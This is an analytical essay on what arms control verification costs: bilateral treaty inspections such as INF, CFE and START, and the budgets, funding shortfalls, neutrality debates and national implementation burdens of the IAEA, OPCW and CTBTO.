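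Inspections under the CFE Treaty were cheaper still. In fiscal 1994 the On-Site Inspection Agency spent $8.6 million ($19 million in 2026 dollars) on them, including escort duties. Krass gives several reasons. The treaty covered only Europe, so nobody inspected bases in the United States. An army officer can count tanks without special training. And when a country scrapped its tanks, inspectors recorded the serial numbers beforehand and returned afterwards to find them on the pieces, instead of staying to watch.

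START dealt with more complicated weapons and cost more. *Costs of Disarmament—Disarming the Costs* (Willett, 2003), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, puts the American bill for fiscal 2001 at $52.5 million, or about $100 million in 2026 dollars. The breakdown is the best available evidence that hosting an inspection costs more than carrying one out. Sending inspectors to Russia cost $6.4 million. Planning, base preparation and technical support at American naval and air bases cost $25.3 million, and escorts and rehearsals another $1.9 million. Hosting therefore cost at least four times as much.

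Inspections can cost the host more than the visiting side, mostly because the host doesn't know where the inspectors will go. The visiting side pays only for the trips it makes, while the host has to keep every listed base ready for a visit that may not happen. The balance also depends on which costs the treaty assigns to each side. Under Open Skies, the visiting side had to cover most of the costs of a flight, and Krass put the host's unrecovered costs at only about $25,000, a fraction of what the visitor spent.

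New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The only cost listed for the treaty in the American defence budget was just over $8 million for fiscal 2012 ($12 million in 2026 dollars), for training, equipping and running the inspection and escort teams. Spring and Dodge (2011) reported this figure in *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty. They suspected that it was a small part of the total, and the START accounts suggest they were right. In 2001 the Navy and Air Force spent about three dollars on START for every dollar the inspection agency spent. If New START was similar, the whole programme cost a little under $50 million a year in 2026 dollars, about a twentieth of the cost of keeping one KH-11 in orbit.

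The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States no longer pays for inspections, but it still pays to maintain its verification skills. According to GAO, the National Nuclear Security Administration spent $23.7 million in fiscal 2022 developing ways to verify nuclear treaties. The tools used for New START are ready for a successor treaty, but devices that measure a warhead's radiation, which would help verify a limit on warheads in storage, may need another five to ten years.

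### Permanent posts at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let each side keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile plant in the other's country. The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk because it still made the legal SS-25, and a banned SS-20 might have left inside an SS-25's casing. The Soviets watched the rocket plant at Magna, Utah.

A permanent post costs more than visits because it has to be staffed whether or not anything happens. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that Votkinsk would need 30 Americans per three-week shift, with about 15 shifts a year. At around $700,000 a shift, mostly for staff, a year would cost about $10 million. Magna would cost the United States more, even though the monitors there would be Soviet. The office assumed that 50–60 Americans per shift would escort and guard them, at $0.8–1.4 million a shift.

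Setting up the posts was a further expense. The United States spent about $40 million to develop and build Cargoscan, the X-ray machine that looked inside missile canisters at Votkinsk. It reportedly spent more than twice as much, $100 million ($250 million in 2026 dollars), on securing communications around Magna so that the Soviet monitors could not eavesdrop. The monitors' housing, an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, cost $1.6 million, according to the official history hosted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists). The American government built the complex and the Soviets paid for it.

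The Soviet Union ran its side more cheaply. It relied on its monitors to inspect by eye instead of using an X-ray machine, and it flew many of its inspectors over on Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning. The United States preferred military aircraft, which added about $3 million to the cost of CFE inspections alone, according to auditors cited by Krass.

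The Congressional Budget Office expected the two posts to cost the United States $30–50 million a year, but GAO found an average of $12.4 million in 1989 dollars ($33 million in 2026 dollars). Even at the lower figure, Krass notes, the posts cost about ten times as much as a full year's inspections of Soviet bases, and he wasn't convinced they were worth it. He has a point about the INF Treaty, since by 1990 neither side had much reason to cheat. But a post may be worth its cost for a treaty that limits production at a few known factories, because monitors at the gate see everything that leaves, while inspectors who visit ten times a year see only a sample of what the factory makes.

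Governments mostly decided that permanent posts weren't worth the cost. In 1990 the United States expected START to include posts at four or five sites in each country. According to Willett, the treaty allowed them at two former Soviet plants and one American one. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk, left the Ukrainian plant after four months, and never had to host monitors, because Russia did not use its right to monitor the plant in Utah. New START had no permanent posts. European governments had already kept them out of the CFE Treaty for a different reason. Monitors would have had access to European arms factories but not to American ones or Soviet ones east of the Urals, which lay outside the treaty's area.

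### Why the forecasts were too high

The table compares the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts, in 1990 dollars, with later figures. The later figures for START come from Willett, and the others come from Krass.

| Cost to the United States | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| INF visits to Soviet bases, 1991–2001 | $10–20 million | $7.5 million (1991 estimate) |
| Posts at Votkinsk and Magna, per year | $30–50 million | $12.4 million (1989 dollars) |
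| INF monitoring, whole life of the treaty | $641–1,216 million | $490 million (1992 estimate) |
| CFE, average per year | $35–178 million | $45 million (1992–94) |
| START recurring costs, per year | $100–390 million | $52.5 million (2001) |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement, average per year | $20–92 million | $120 million (1994–99, projected) |

In 2026 dollars, the forecast cost of verifying the INF Treaty over its lifetime was $1.6–3 billion, and a later estimate was about $1.2 billion. Krass attributes the forecast to the Congressional Budget Office, but the office's 1990 study gives a higher range, $775–1,550 million before adjusting for inflation. That range also includes the cost of destroying American missiles. Subtracting this cost narrows the gap between the two ranges but doesn't close it.

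The forecasts were too high partly because the forecasters were pricing treaties that did not exist yet. Permanent posts made up $80–210 million of the annual START forecast. Without them, the forecast would have been about $20–180 million, a range that includes the actual 2001 cost of about $39 million in 1990 dollars. The estimate was reasonable for the treaty negotiators seemed likely to agree on, and cost was one of their reasons for changing that treaty. The top of the CFE range was high because nobody knew how many American bases in Europe would close, or whether any closures should be attributed to the treaty.

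The two columns also cover different costs. The Congressional Budget Office tried to estimate what a private firm would charge for the whole job, including salaries and wear on the aircraft. The later figures mostly leave out military pay. A former director of the On-Site Inspection Agency said the agency received about $30 million a year in "free" salaries on top of a budget of under $100 million. Adding a third to the later figures to account for such salaries would narrow the gaps but not close the one for Votkinsk and Magna.

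The rest seems to have been real savings, as inspectors found cheaper ways to work. But the chemical weapons agreement is a reason not to count on such savings. Soldiers already knew how to count missiles and tanks, but methods for checking chemicals had to be invented. By 1993 the United States had spent $165 million preparing for the agreement, about 60% of it on research, and auditors expected the annual cost to exceed the top of the forecast. Their projection includes some aid to Russia and some money for the future international inspectorate.

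### Adding up the treaties

In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost to the United States of five agreements that were under negotiation or awaiting final approval. One was the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which covered blasts for purposes such as digging canals and was a companion to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

| Agreement | One-time cost (millions of 1990 dollars) | Annual cost (millions of 1990 dollars) | Annual cost (millions of 2026 dollars) |
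|---|---|---|---|
| START | 410–1,830 | 100–390 | 250–980 |
| CFE | 105–780 | 25–100 | 60–250 |
| Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties | 85–200 | 50–100 | 125–250 |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement | 45–220 | 15–70 | 40–175 |
| Total | 645–3,030 | 190–660 | 475–1,650 |

The totals omit the cost of any extra satellites. They also omit the cost of destroying America's chemical weapons, which Congress had ordered before the agreement, and of the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention, which the office thought might add as much as $500 million a year. The office expected the testing treaties to cost at least as much per year as CFE, largely because of CORRTEX, the cable method for measuring explosions.

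Krass did his own sum six years later, when more of the treaties were in operation.

| Item | Annual cost to the United States (millions of dollars, mid-1990s) |
|---|---|
| Research on verification | 220 |
| INF | 20 |
| CFE | 35 |
| IAEA safeguards (US share) | 20 |
| START | 50–100 |
| Open Skies | 3–5 |
| Chemical weapons treaties | 100–150 |
| Aid to former Soviet states for disarmament | 400 |
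| Running export controls | 50 |
| Total as published | 945–1,045 |

The rows add up to about $45 million less than the published total, apparently because of rounding. The total of about $1 billion ($2.2 billion in 2026 dollars) is often a poor guide to what verification costs, because some 40% of it is aid to help Russia and its neighbours disarm, and another part pays for export controls, which are a separate activity. Excluding those two rows, the United States spent about $450–550 million a year, nearly half of it on research.

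However, the table leaves out satellites, secret research and most military salaries. It also leaves out the destruction of American chemical weapons, which was on course to cost more than $10 billion, and the sales that American companies lost to export controls, which Krass guessed at $1–10 billion a year. Adding his highest figure for satellites would double the total.

Officials at the time thought $1 billion was a lot of money. In 1995 the inspector general of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that the country could not fund all the agreements then planned. The $1 billion was 0.4% of the US military budget.

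### Did the treaties pay for themselves?

A treaty that cuts weapons also cuts the cost of operating and replacing them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the five agreements would eventually save at least $9.2 billion a year ($23 billion in 2026 dollars), nearly all of it from START and CFE. It assumed that the United States would withdraw and disband two of its four and two-thirds armoured divisions in Europe and two of its approximately eight fighter wings there. It also assumed that the United States would retire older missiles and bombers. The treaties might cost more than they saved for the first year or two, because the one-time costs come early.

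The main objection, which the office itself raised, is that the Soviet threat was already fading and the United States might have made these cuts anyway, in which case the treaties saved little or nothing. But the office thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to destroy its largest missiles and thousands of tanks unless a treaty required it, and that without those cuts the United States might have kept more of its own forces. Krass takes a similar view of CFE. The American withdrawal from Europe saved $10–14 billion a year, but he thinks it would be an exaggeration to credit the treaty with all of that.

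Nobody can settle how much of the savings the treaties caused, but we can calculate the share needed to cover their costs. Spread over ten years, the one-time costs in the 1990 table add $65–303 million a year to the annual costs, for a total of about $255–960 million a year. The treaties therefore needed to produce between 3% and 10% of the expected savings to break even. CFE cost about $45 million a year at first, so it needed to produce less than 0.5% of the savings from the withdrawal. That is possible even if the end of the Cold War caused nearly all of those savings.

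Estimates of the savings vary widely. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office told the Senate that the INF Treaty could save up to $1.1 billion a year. Senator Jesse Helms asked GAO for a second estimate, which was $219 million for 1988 and $240 million for 1989. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1989) counted 16,701 military and civilian posts tied to the missiles, but moving soldiers to other units does not save their salaries. For START, Krass cites savings that average about $9 billion a year over 15 years, while Willett puts them at roughly $640 million a year. Even Willett's figure exceeds the costs, including about $250 million a year in American aid for dismantling Soviet weapons. Her study gives the net gain over about ten years as $1.23 billion in one place and $1.52 billion in another.

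A treaty can also create expenses that far exceed the cost of verifying it. When Krass was writing, monitoring the proposed ban on all nuclear tests looked likely to cost $60–80 million a year worldwide. But the US Department of Energy planned to spend $3.6–4 billion a year on laboratories and maintenance to make sure that American warheads would still work without tests. Some of that spending would have happened even without a ban. One new laser laboratory, intended mainly to make up for the lack of tests, would cost at least $1.1 billion to build and about $115 million a year to run. That was more than the United States could save by giving up the handful of tests it would otherwise have carried out each year.

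## Funding and running an international inspectorate

An international inspectorate depends on its members to agree on a budget and pay their shares, and in 2026 the largest contributors were late in paying. Three bodies do most international inspection work: the IAEA in Vienna, the OPCW in The Hague, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, which runs the sensors that detect nuclear tests. Together, the IAEA's verification work and the entire operations of the other two cost roughly $400 million a year, less than half the cost of keeping one KH-11 satellite in orbit.

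### What the money buys

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, 39% of the agency's operating budget. The rest goes to nuclear safety, energy, medicine, administration and help for developing countries.

| Nuclear verification, 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
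| Computing and communications | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |
| Total | 171.4 |

The divisions that send people into the field get only 40% of the money. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states. The IAEA also took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. In 2024 it counted just over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites.

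The IAEA's verification budget was the same in 2025 as in 2026, so a field activity cost about €57,000 on average, or €23,000 counting only the inspection divisions. An INF inspection cost about $145,000 in today's money for staff time and transport alone. The IAEA's activities are cheaper mainly because they are smaller. NEI Magazine reported that its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about five inspector-days per activity, compared with up to 70 for an INF inspection.

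The average covers everything from a quick look at a small research reactor to a long stocktaking at a plant that handles plutonium. It omits money the IAEA hopes to get from donors. The agency puts its verification needs for 2026 at €223.7 million, of which members' dues do not cover €51.3 million. If donors filled that gap, the average would be about €75,000. The agency has also set nothing aside for its retired staff's health insurance, a liability of €409 million, nearly as much as its annual operating budget. The average does not show whether inspectors are reaching the places that matter most, such as Iran, where the IAEA stopped all fieldwork in February 2026 because of the war (IAEA, 2026).

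The unit cost of an OPCW inspection depends heavily on whether it is calculated as an average or as the cost of each additional inspection. Members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, of which the OPCW (2025) assigned €33.2 million to verification, with 210 inspections of industrial sites. That averages €158,000 per inspection. For 2027 they approved €34.2 million for verification and 241 inspections, an average of €142,000. The verification budget thus rises by less than €1 million for 31 more inspections, or about €31,000 for each additional inspection.

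Pay and prices also change from year to year, so €31,000 is only a rough guide to the cost of one more inspection. Still, most of the verification budget evidently pays for things the OPCW needs however many sites it visits. Some of it pays for other work, such as checking the destruction of old chemical weapons. Dividing the whole budget by 210 inspections gives €395,000 per inspection. The lowest of these figures is the most relevant to a government that wants to add a few inspections to an existing programme, and the highest to one that wants to create an inspectorate.

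The CTBTO offers little evidence of what inspections cost, because its treaty does not allow any until it enters into force. It runs a network of seismographs, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound, and samplers that catch radioactive particles and gases. About 300 of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are working. The network took more than 25 years and about $1 billion to build, and the organisation now spends about $130 million a year, or some $430,000 per working facility. That spending also covers a data centre in Vienna and inspection rehearsals, but not the running costs of 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which the host countries pay.

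The network costs about the same in a year with no nuclear tests as in a year with several. It detected all six of North Korea's tests. It is also one of the few verification systems that cost close to what was forecast. In the mid-1990s, people expected it to cost $60–80 million a year, or $130–175 million in 2026 dollars.

### Dividing the bill

Most UN bodies set assessed contributions by the UN's scale, which is based on national income, with a discount for poorer countries, a maximum share of 22% and a minimum of 0.001%. The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO adapt this scale to their own memberships. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's food agency, shows a typical split, in which the United States owes 22%, China 20%, Japan 6.9%, Germany 5.7%, the United Kingdom 4% and France 3.9%, together 62% of the budget. At the OPCW, a share of 0.001% comes to about €800 a year.

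This makes an inspectorate affordable for small states but dependent on a few large ones. At the IAEA, the United States and China together owe 45%, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

An inspectorate could instead charge the states it inspects. The OPCW does this in one case, by billing states for checks on the destruction of their chemical weapons. That income has shrunk to about €250,000 for 2026 because the declared stockpiles are gone. Charging for routine inspections would be harder to defend, because a state that had done nothing wrong would pay more for closer inspection and would have a reason to argue for fewer visits.

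### Zero growth

The large payers have the most to lose from a growing budget, but in the IAEA's General Conference each has one vote like everyone else. Pearls and Irritations traces their response to the Geneva Group, an informal club of major Western contributors that began consulting in the 1960s about how to restrain UN budgets. In the 1980s it pushed for *zero real growth*, under which a budget rises only with inflation. Later it moved to *zero nominal growth*, under which the budget stays the same in euros or dollars and inflation eats into it. If a budget B stays flat while prices rise by a fraction π each year, its purchasing power after t years is

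B / (1 + π)^t

At 2% inflation, ten years of zero nominal growth cut a budget's purchasing power by 18%.

The IAEA's secretariat asked for zero real growth in 2026 and 2027, which it calculated as a 3.8% increase each year, but members agreed on zero nominal growth. The IAEA puts the loss at €51 million over the two years, and the same method gives a loss of about €20 million for verification. The 3.8% is higher than expected inflation because it includes a correction factor of 1.8 points. At the 2% inflation that forecasters expected, the whole agency loses about €27 million. The secretariat found €4.4 million in savings for the two years, far less than either estimate of the agency's total loss.

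The IAEA can't choose how much nuclear material there is to check, so its workload can grow even when its budget doesn't. A fixed budget forces managers to look for savings, and nobody has shown that international agencies spend all their money well, but inspections can suffer too. Krass describes what happened under zero real growth, the more generous of the two budget policies. From 1984, the agency's safeguards budget stayed roughly flat after inflation while about ten more facilities a year came under safeguards. Inspection effort fell from 11,000 person-days in 1990 to about 9,500 in 1994, and the share of facilities where the agency fully met its inspection goals fell from 83% to 68%.

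In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated zero-growth budgets amounted to real cuts and would eventually harm the agency's work. It still agreed to another zero-growth budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus.

Donors can make up part of the loss with voluntary money, but they decide what it pays for. The IAEA depends on them for about 85% of the €50 million it needs in 2026 for nuclear security (protecting material from theft and sabotage), compared with 23% for verification. Keeping the verification share low makes sense because a government accused of cheating could otherwise say that its accuser had paid for the investigation.

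### When members pay late

An adequate budget helps an inspectorate only once states pay their dues. In May 2026 the EU (2026) complained that €124.2 million in IAEA dues was still outstanding, "nearly one third" of the assessment for 2025. That sum is 28% of the €439 million in the agency's own budget, but the EU was right to call the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented and to worry about it.

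The IAEA still spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, so the shortfall apparently did little to reduce that year's work, but it left less cash for 2026. By June 2026, according to the EU (2026), the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid that year's dues. The agency was still operating in the autumn, but the crisis had not ended.

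Inspectorates keep a reserve called a working capital fund for such gaps. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover a month of spending. The €124.2 million shortfall was equivalent to more than three months. A fund of this size could not cover a year of missed payments by the largest contributor, which owes 22% of the budget, or more than two and a half times the fund.

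The OPCW ran into this problem. In November 2025 it had 32 members in arrears, but the size of their contributions matters more than the number of late payers. A year later Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, put the missing sum at about €20 million in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). At 22% of the budget, the American share would be about €17.6 million. The target for the OPCW's reserve is €8–9 million, about half the American share.

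The United States is also behind on its payments to organizations outside arms control. By the end of August 2026, it had paid the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) nothing for the year, and it owed even more from earlier years. The arrears do not necessarily mean that American officials think the inspectorates are useless. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had said two agencies facing limits on their American funding directly advanced US national security.

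The penalty for not paying is weak. An IAEA member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a large payer can withhold money for a long time and still vote. Pearls and Irritations calls the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour". Whether or not the two governments intend to bully, paying late gives them influence that a member owing €800 does not have.

When members pay late, an organisation can cancel work for lack of money and later report a surplus for the same year. If dues reach the OPCW after that year's books close, it can't spend them on the work they were meant for, and the money counts as a "cash surplus" under its rules. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million, mostly from late dues. The members made an exception to use it for security at the headquarters, for work in Syria and for the next two budgets.

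### What gets cut

Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the IAEA's operating budget, and travel and equipment about 4% each. An agency that runs short of money mid-year can't quickly dismiss staff, so it postpones trips, repairs and purchases that its staff need to do their jobs. For longer-term savings, the IAEA has trimmed staff benefits.

The OPCW cut inspections themselves. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* points out that the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 were 13% fewer than the 241 a year that had been normal before the pandemic, and that the 241 planned for 2027 would only restore the old level. India wanted the OPCW to save on administration instead. The figures above suggest that this was reasonable, because dropping 31 inspections saves only about €1 million.

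In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, ordered a pause in operational activities from 1 December. Deutsch reported that work to destroy banned munitions in Syria might have to stop. If the pause cancels a twelfth of the year's industry inspections, at €31,000 each, it will save about €500,000. Stopping other operations will save more, but most of the €20 million shortfall will remain because most costs are fixed. An inspectorate that loses a quarter of its income may therefore have to give up far more than a quarter of its inspections.

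### The neutrality problem

Inspectors should presumably spend most of their time where cheating is most likely, but for most of its history the IAEA did nearly the opposite. Because it has to treat its members equally, it assumed that the risk in a country was proportional to the amount of nuclear material there, and rich industrial states had the most. Krass reports that in the mid-1990s the agency spent 60% of its safeguards budget on Germany and Japan, another 10% on Canada, and 8–10% on the five recognised nuclear powers. In all, at least 85% went on countries that, in his view, posed virtually no threat.

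The safeguards budget was then about $70 million a year, so about $42 million went to safeguards in Germany and Japan and at most $10.5 million to those in all the countries that might have caused concern. Moving a quarter of the money spent on Germany and Japan would have doubled spending on the countries of possible concern. Krass thought most people would gladly have given up ten years of routine checks in Canada for one day at two waste sites in North Korea. But the IAEA already wanted to visit those sites, and North Korea's refusal, not the budget, prevented it.

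The case for inspecting Germany and Japan is stronger than it looks from the figures. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany was one of the countries whose nuclear ambitions most worried its neighbours, and a list of suspects from that decade would look strange today. Krass also argues that checking the rich states makes it politically possible to check the others. A government that might want a bomb can't easily object to inspections when inspectors spend even more time in Japan.

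The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem by limiting how often inspectors can visit any one country. For most ordinary chemical plants, the yearly maximum is

3 + 5% of the country's declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 1,000 plants therefore gets at most 20 inspections, covering 2% of its plants. A country with 20 plants can get four, covering 20%. The cap stops a few countries with big chemical industries from using up all the inspections, but it also makes a violator in one of those countries less likely to be inspected.

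### Judging the state as a whole

Iraq's secret weapons programme persuaded the IAEA's members that counting declared material was not enough. In 1997 they approved the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement that gives the agency more information about a state's nuclear activities and access to more places. If a state has the protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, the agency can draw the *broader conclusion* that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then inspect that state's declared sites less often.

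The *state-level approach* extends this idea. Analysts first work out how a particular country could get material for a bomb, such as by taking fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long each step would take and decide which steps the agency must be able to detect, and how soon. Then they choose the cheapest combination of inspections, cameras, satellite images and other checks that would detect those steps in time. Two countries with identical reactors can receive different numbers of visits because only one has the technology to use stolen fuel.

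Russia led the opposition to this between about 2012 and 2014. It argued that the agency was replacing a uniform rule with the opinions of its staff, who might rely on intelligence supplied by the United States and its allies. Russia said that states Western governments disliked would then get more inspections for political reasons. The objection was serious because neutrality is an inspectorate's main political advantage.

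The IAEA said in 2014 that it pursued the same general objectives in every state and adjusted only the means. It listed the factors it would consider, including a state's nuclear technology, the quality of its own nuclear accounting, the agreements it had signed and its record of cooperation. Politics and alliances were not on the list. The differences in treatment are easier to defend because most of the factors are technical and a state can earn fewer inspections by accepting the Additional Protocol. But assessing cooperation is partly a matter of judgement, as is deciding which routes to a bomb are plausible. The agency can reduce suspicion of bias by publishing its criteria and explaining its decisions, though I doubt that any method that takes account of differences between states could remove it.

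The EU (2026) supports the approach as more efficient. Its members also benefit from it, because many have a lot of nuclear material and would otherwise host many inspections. In its report for 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the Additional Protocol.

The current budget suggests that inspection spending has shifted away from Japan and Germany. The division covering East Asia and Australasia, including Japan, has €19.6 million, and the one covering Europe, including Germany, has €19.8 million. The third division, which covers the Middle East, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, has the most, at €29.3 million. Even if Japan and Germany used the entire budgets of the first two divisions, they would account for 57% of spending across the three. Their true share must be far lower, since those two divisions also cover South Korea,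 France, Ukraine and many other countries. The state-level approach can't explain the whole shift, because Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 and the nuclear industry has grown elsewhere.

### Finding and keeping inspectors

Pearls and Irritations puts the number of IAEA inspectors at about 800. If that were right, each inspector would spend only 18 days a year in the field, so the figure probably covers the whole safeguards department, including analysts and technicians.

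The agencies have to recruit skilled staff from a wide range of backgrounds. Under the OPCW budget decision, the director-general is to consider geographical and gender balance when making appointments, and the IAEA reached equal numbers of men and women in its professional grades in 2025. A mixed staff helps an inspectorate to look neutral. But few countries have many people who understand enrichment plants, so an agency that hires from everywhere has to do more of the training itself.

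All three bodies also normally limit professional staff to about seven years, with exceptions. The limit lets more nationalities take a turn and prevents a permanent bureaucracy from forming, but it also wastes training. If a new inspector needs a year to become fully useful, about 14 of every 100 inspectors would be learning the job at any time, compared with five if careers lasted 20 years. The limit also puts independence at risk, because an inspector whose contract is running out may be hoping for a job with their home government.

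Cutting benefits makes recruitment harder. The EU supported the IAEA's efforts to contain the cost of health insurance for retired staff, but hoped these efforts would not hurt the agency's ability to hire and keep people.

### Have cameras and sensors made it cheaper?

A camera that sends its pictures to Vienna can replace some visits. Suppose a site needs a check every month, and each visit costs €23,000, the inspection divisions' average for a field activity. Twelve visits cost €276,000 a year. If remote cameras and seals let inspectors come only four times, the agency saves €184,000 a year, and the equipment is worthwhile if buying, maintaining and monitoring it costs less than that per year. The agency gets the full saving only if it can then employ fewer inspectors or send them somewhere more useful.

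The IAEA has become only modestly more efficient since 1994, at best. At the end of that year it had 858 facilities and other locations under safeguards, at a cost of about $180,000 each in 2026 dollars. It now has more than 1,300, and today's budget comes to about $145,000 for each, a fifth less. That comparison leaves out donors' money, and many of the added sites may be small. Inspectors spent about 11 days per site in both 1994 and 2023, though the two counts may define a day differently. That number should have dropped if automation had replaced inspectors on a large scale.

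Instruments, computing and information analysis together take €57.6 million of the verification budget, almost as much as the inspection divisions. Somebody has to service the cameras, review the pictures and protect the data from hackers. The IAEA also has €11.1 million of capital needs for verification in 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover, and it lists paying for safeguards equipment among its main challenges.

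Sensors are cheapest to install when they are planned before a plant is built. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes the IAEA's efforts to persuade reactor designers to plan for safeguards from the start, which is meant to make inspections less burdensome and avoid expensive alterations later. Early planning also appeals to the agency because the plant's builder may bear some of the cost.

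## Meeting the obligations at home and protecting secrets

An inspectorate depends on national officials for most of its information. Each government has to turn the treaty into domestic law, find the companies the treaty covers, collect figures from them and escort foreign inspectors. It may also have to destroy weapons, turn away export orders and put military secrets at risk. Meeting these obligations can cost far more than the checking itself.

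### What a member does after ratifying

A treaty binds governments, so a government usually needs a law before it can demand figures from a company or prosecute a chemist. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because it covers so much private industry. According to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, members must enact criminal penalties and tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what measures they have taken. They must also make sure that anyone who handles toxic chemicals on their territory does so for peaceful purposes.

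The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists seven measures that every member needs, and members with a chemical industry have to do more. A member's law has to define the convention's terms, control the listed chemicals and require reports of trade in them, prohibit what the convention prohibits, set penalties, and apply those penalties to offences abroad. It also has to let the government issue detailed regulations. The seventh measure is a national authority, the office that deals with both the OPCW and domestic companies.

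The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry makes many of the Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Members also declare plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, because these plants might be able to switch to making weapons.

Britain's national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It must declare each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. It must also declare planned work before the year begins, at least 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days ahead for Schedules 2 and 3. It licenses anyone who makes or keeps Schedule 1 chemicals (11 organisations received licences in 2025)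 and ensures the country never holds more than a tonne of them in total. In 2025 it hosted five inspections, three at ordinary chemical plants and two at the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

Britain chooses to do some of this work. In 2025, 253 organisations reported amounts too small to declare site by site, which the government adds up into national totals. Britain sets no minimum for reporting these amounts, so even tiny users have to report.

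The burden on a typical company is modest. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that one set of the convention's forms takes 725 businesses 15,815 hours a year, or about 22 hours each. At $100 an hour, that time would cost them about $1.6 million in total. The notice lists the cost to the public as zero, apparently because that figure excludes staff time.

Passing domestic rules can take a state longer than filling in the treaty's forms. The United States, one of the convention's main sponsors, ratified it in April 1997 but did not publish the rules for American industry until 30 December 1999, 32 months later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

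### Late reports and missing laws

By July 2025, 192 of the convention's 193 members had a national authority, but only 130 had laws covering all seven measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them. The remaining 27 had passed no law or had not told the OPCW about one. When the OPCW asked all its members for an update that year, only nine of these 27 replied.

Several governments told the OPCW that they had too few staff, had lost experienced people and kept poor records of what they had already done. Some reported fewer measures than in earlier years, and a few corrected their answers when the OPCW queried them. The survey relies on governments' own answers, so it is only a rough guide to which laws exist and an even rougher one to whether anybody enforces them.

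More members have laws in all the key areas than two decades ago. In 2003 about a third said they did, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an article on a blog about chemical warfare. The share is now two-thirds, although the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Progress has slowed, and the number of members with any such law rose by only two in the year to July 2025, according to a statement to the OPCW (2025).

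Late declarations are common too. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 members declared relevant activities for 2024 and 21 of them missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Ten of the 21 were less than a month late, while Kuwait filed 364 days late.

Small or poor administrations account for only some of this. Belgium missed the deadline by a day, Ireland by two days, Singapore by four and Denmark by 16. A declaration that arrives on 1 April instead of 31 March does no harm, but one that is a year late gives inspectors an out-of-date list of sites to choose from. A missing declaration is worse, because inspectors may not know that a site exists. In May 2025 the OPCW was asking eight members that had declared activities for 2023 why they had sent nothing for 2024, according to its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States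 Parties of Declarations* (2025). Tonga had not yet sent its first declaration.

The IAEA has a similar problem with some of its smallest members, although late reports are not the cause. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew no conclusion about 15 of them. All 15 had a *small quantities protocol*, which spares a state with little or no nuclear material most of the usual reporting and inspection. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the original version of this protocol suspends both the state's duty to report all its nuclear material at the outset and the agency's right to inspect. The 15 states therefore hadn't broken a rule, but the agency had no sound basis for vouching for them.

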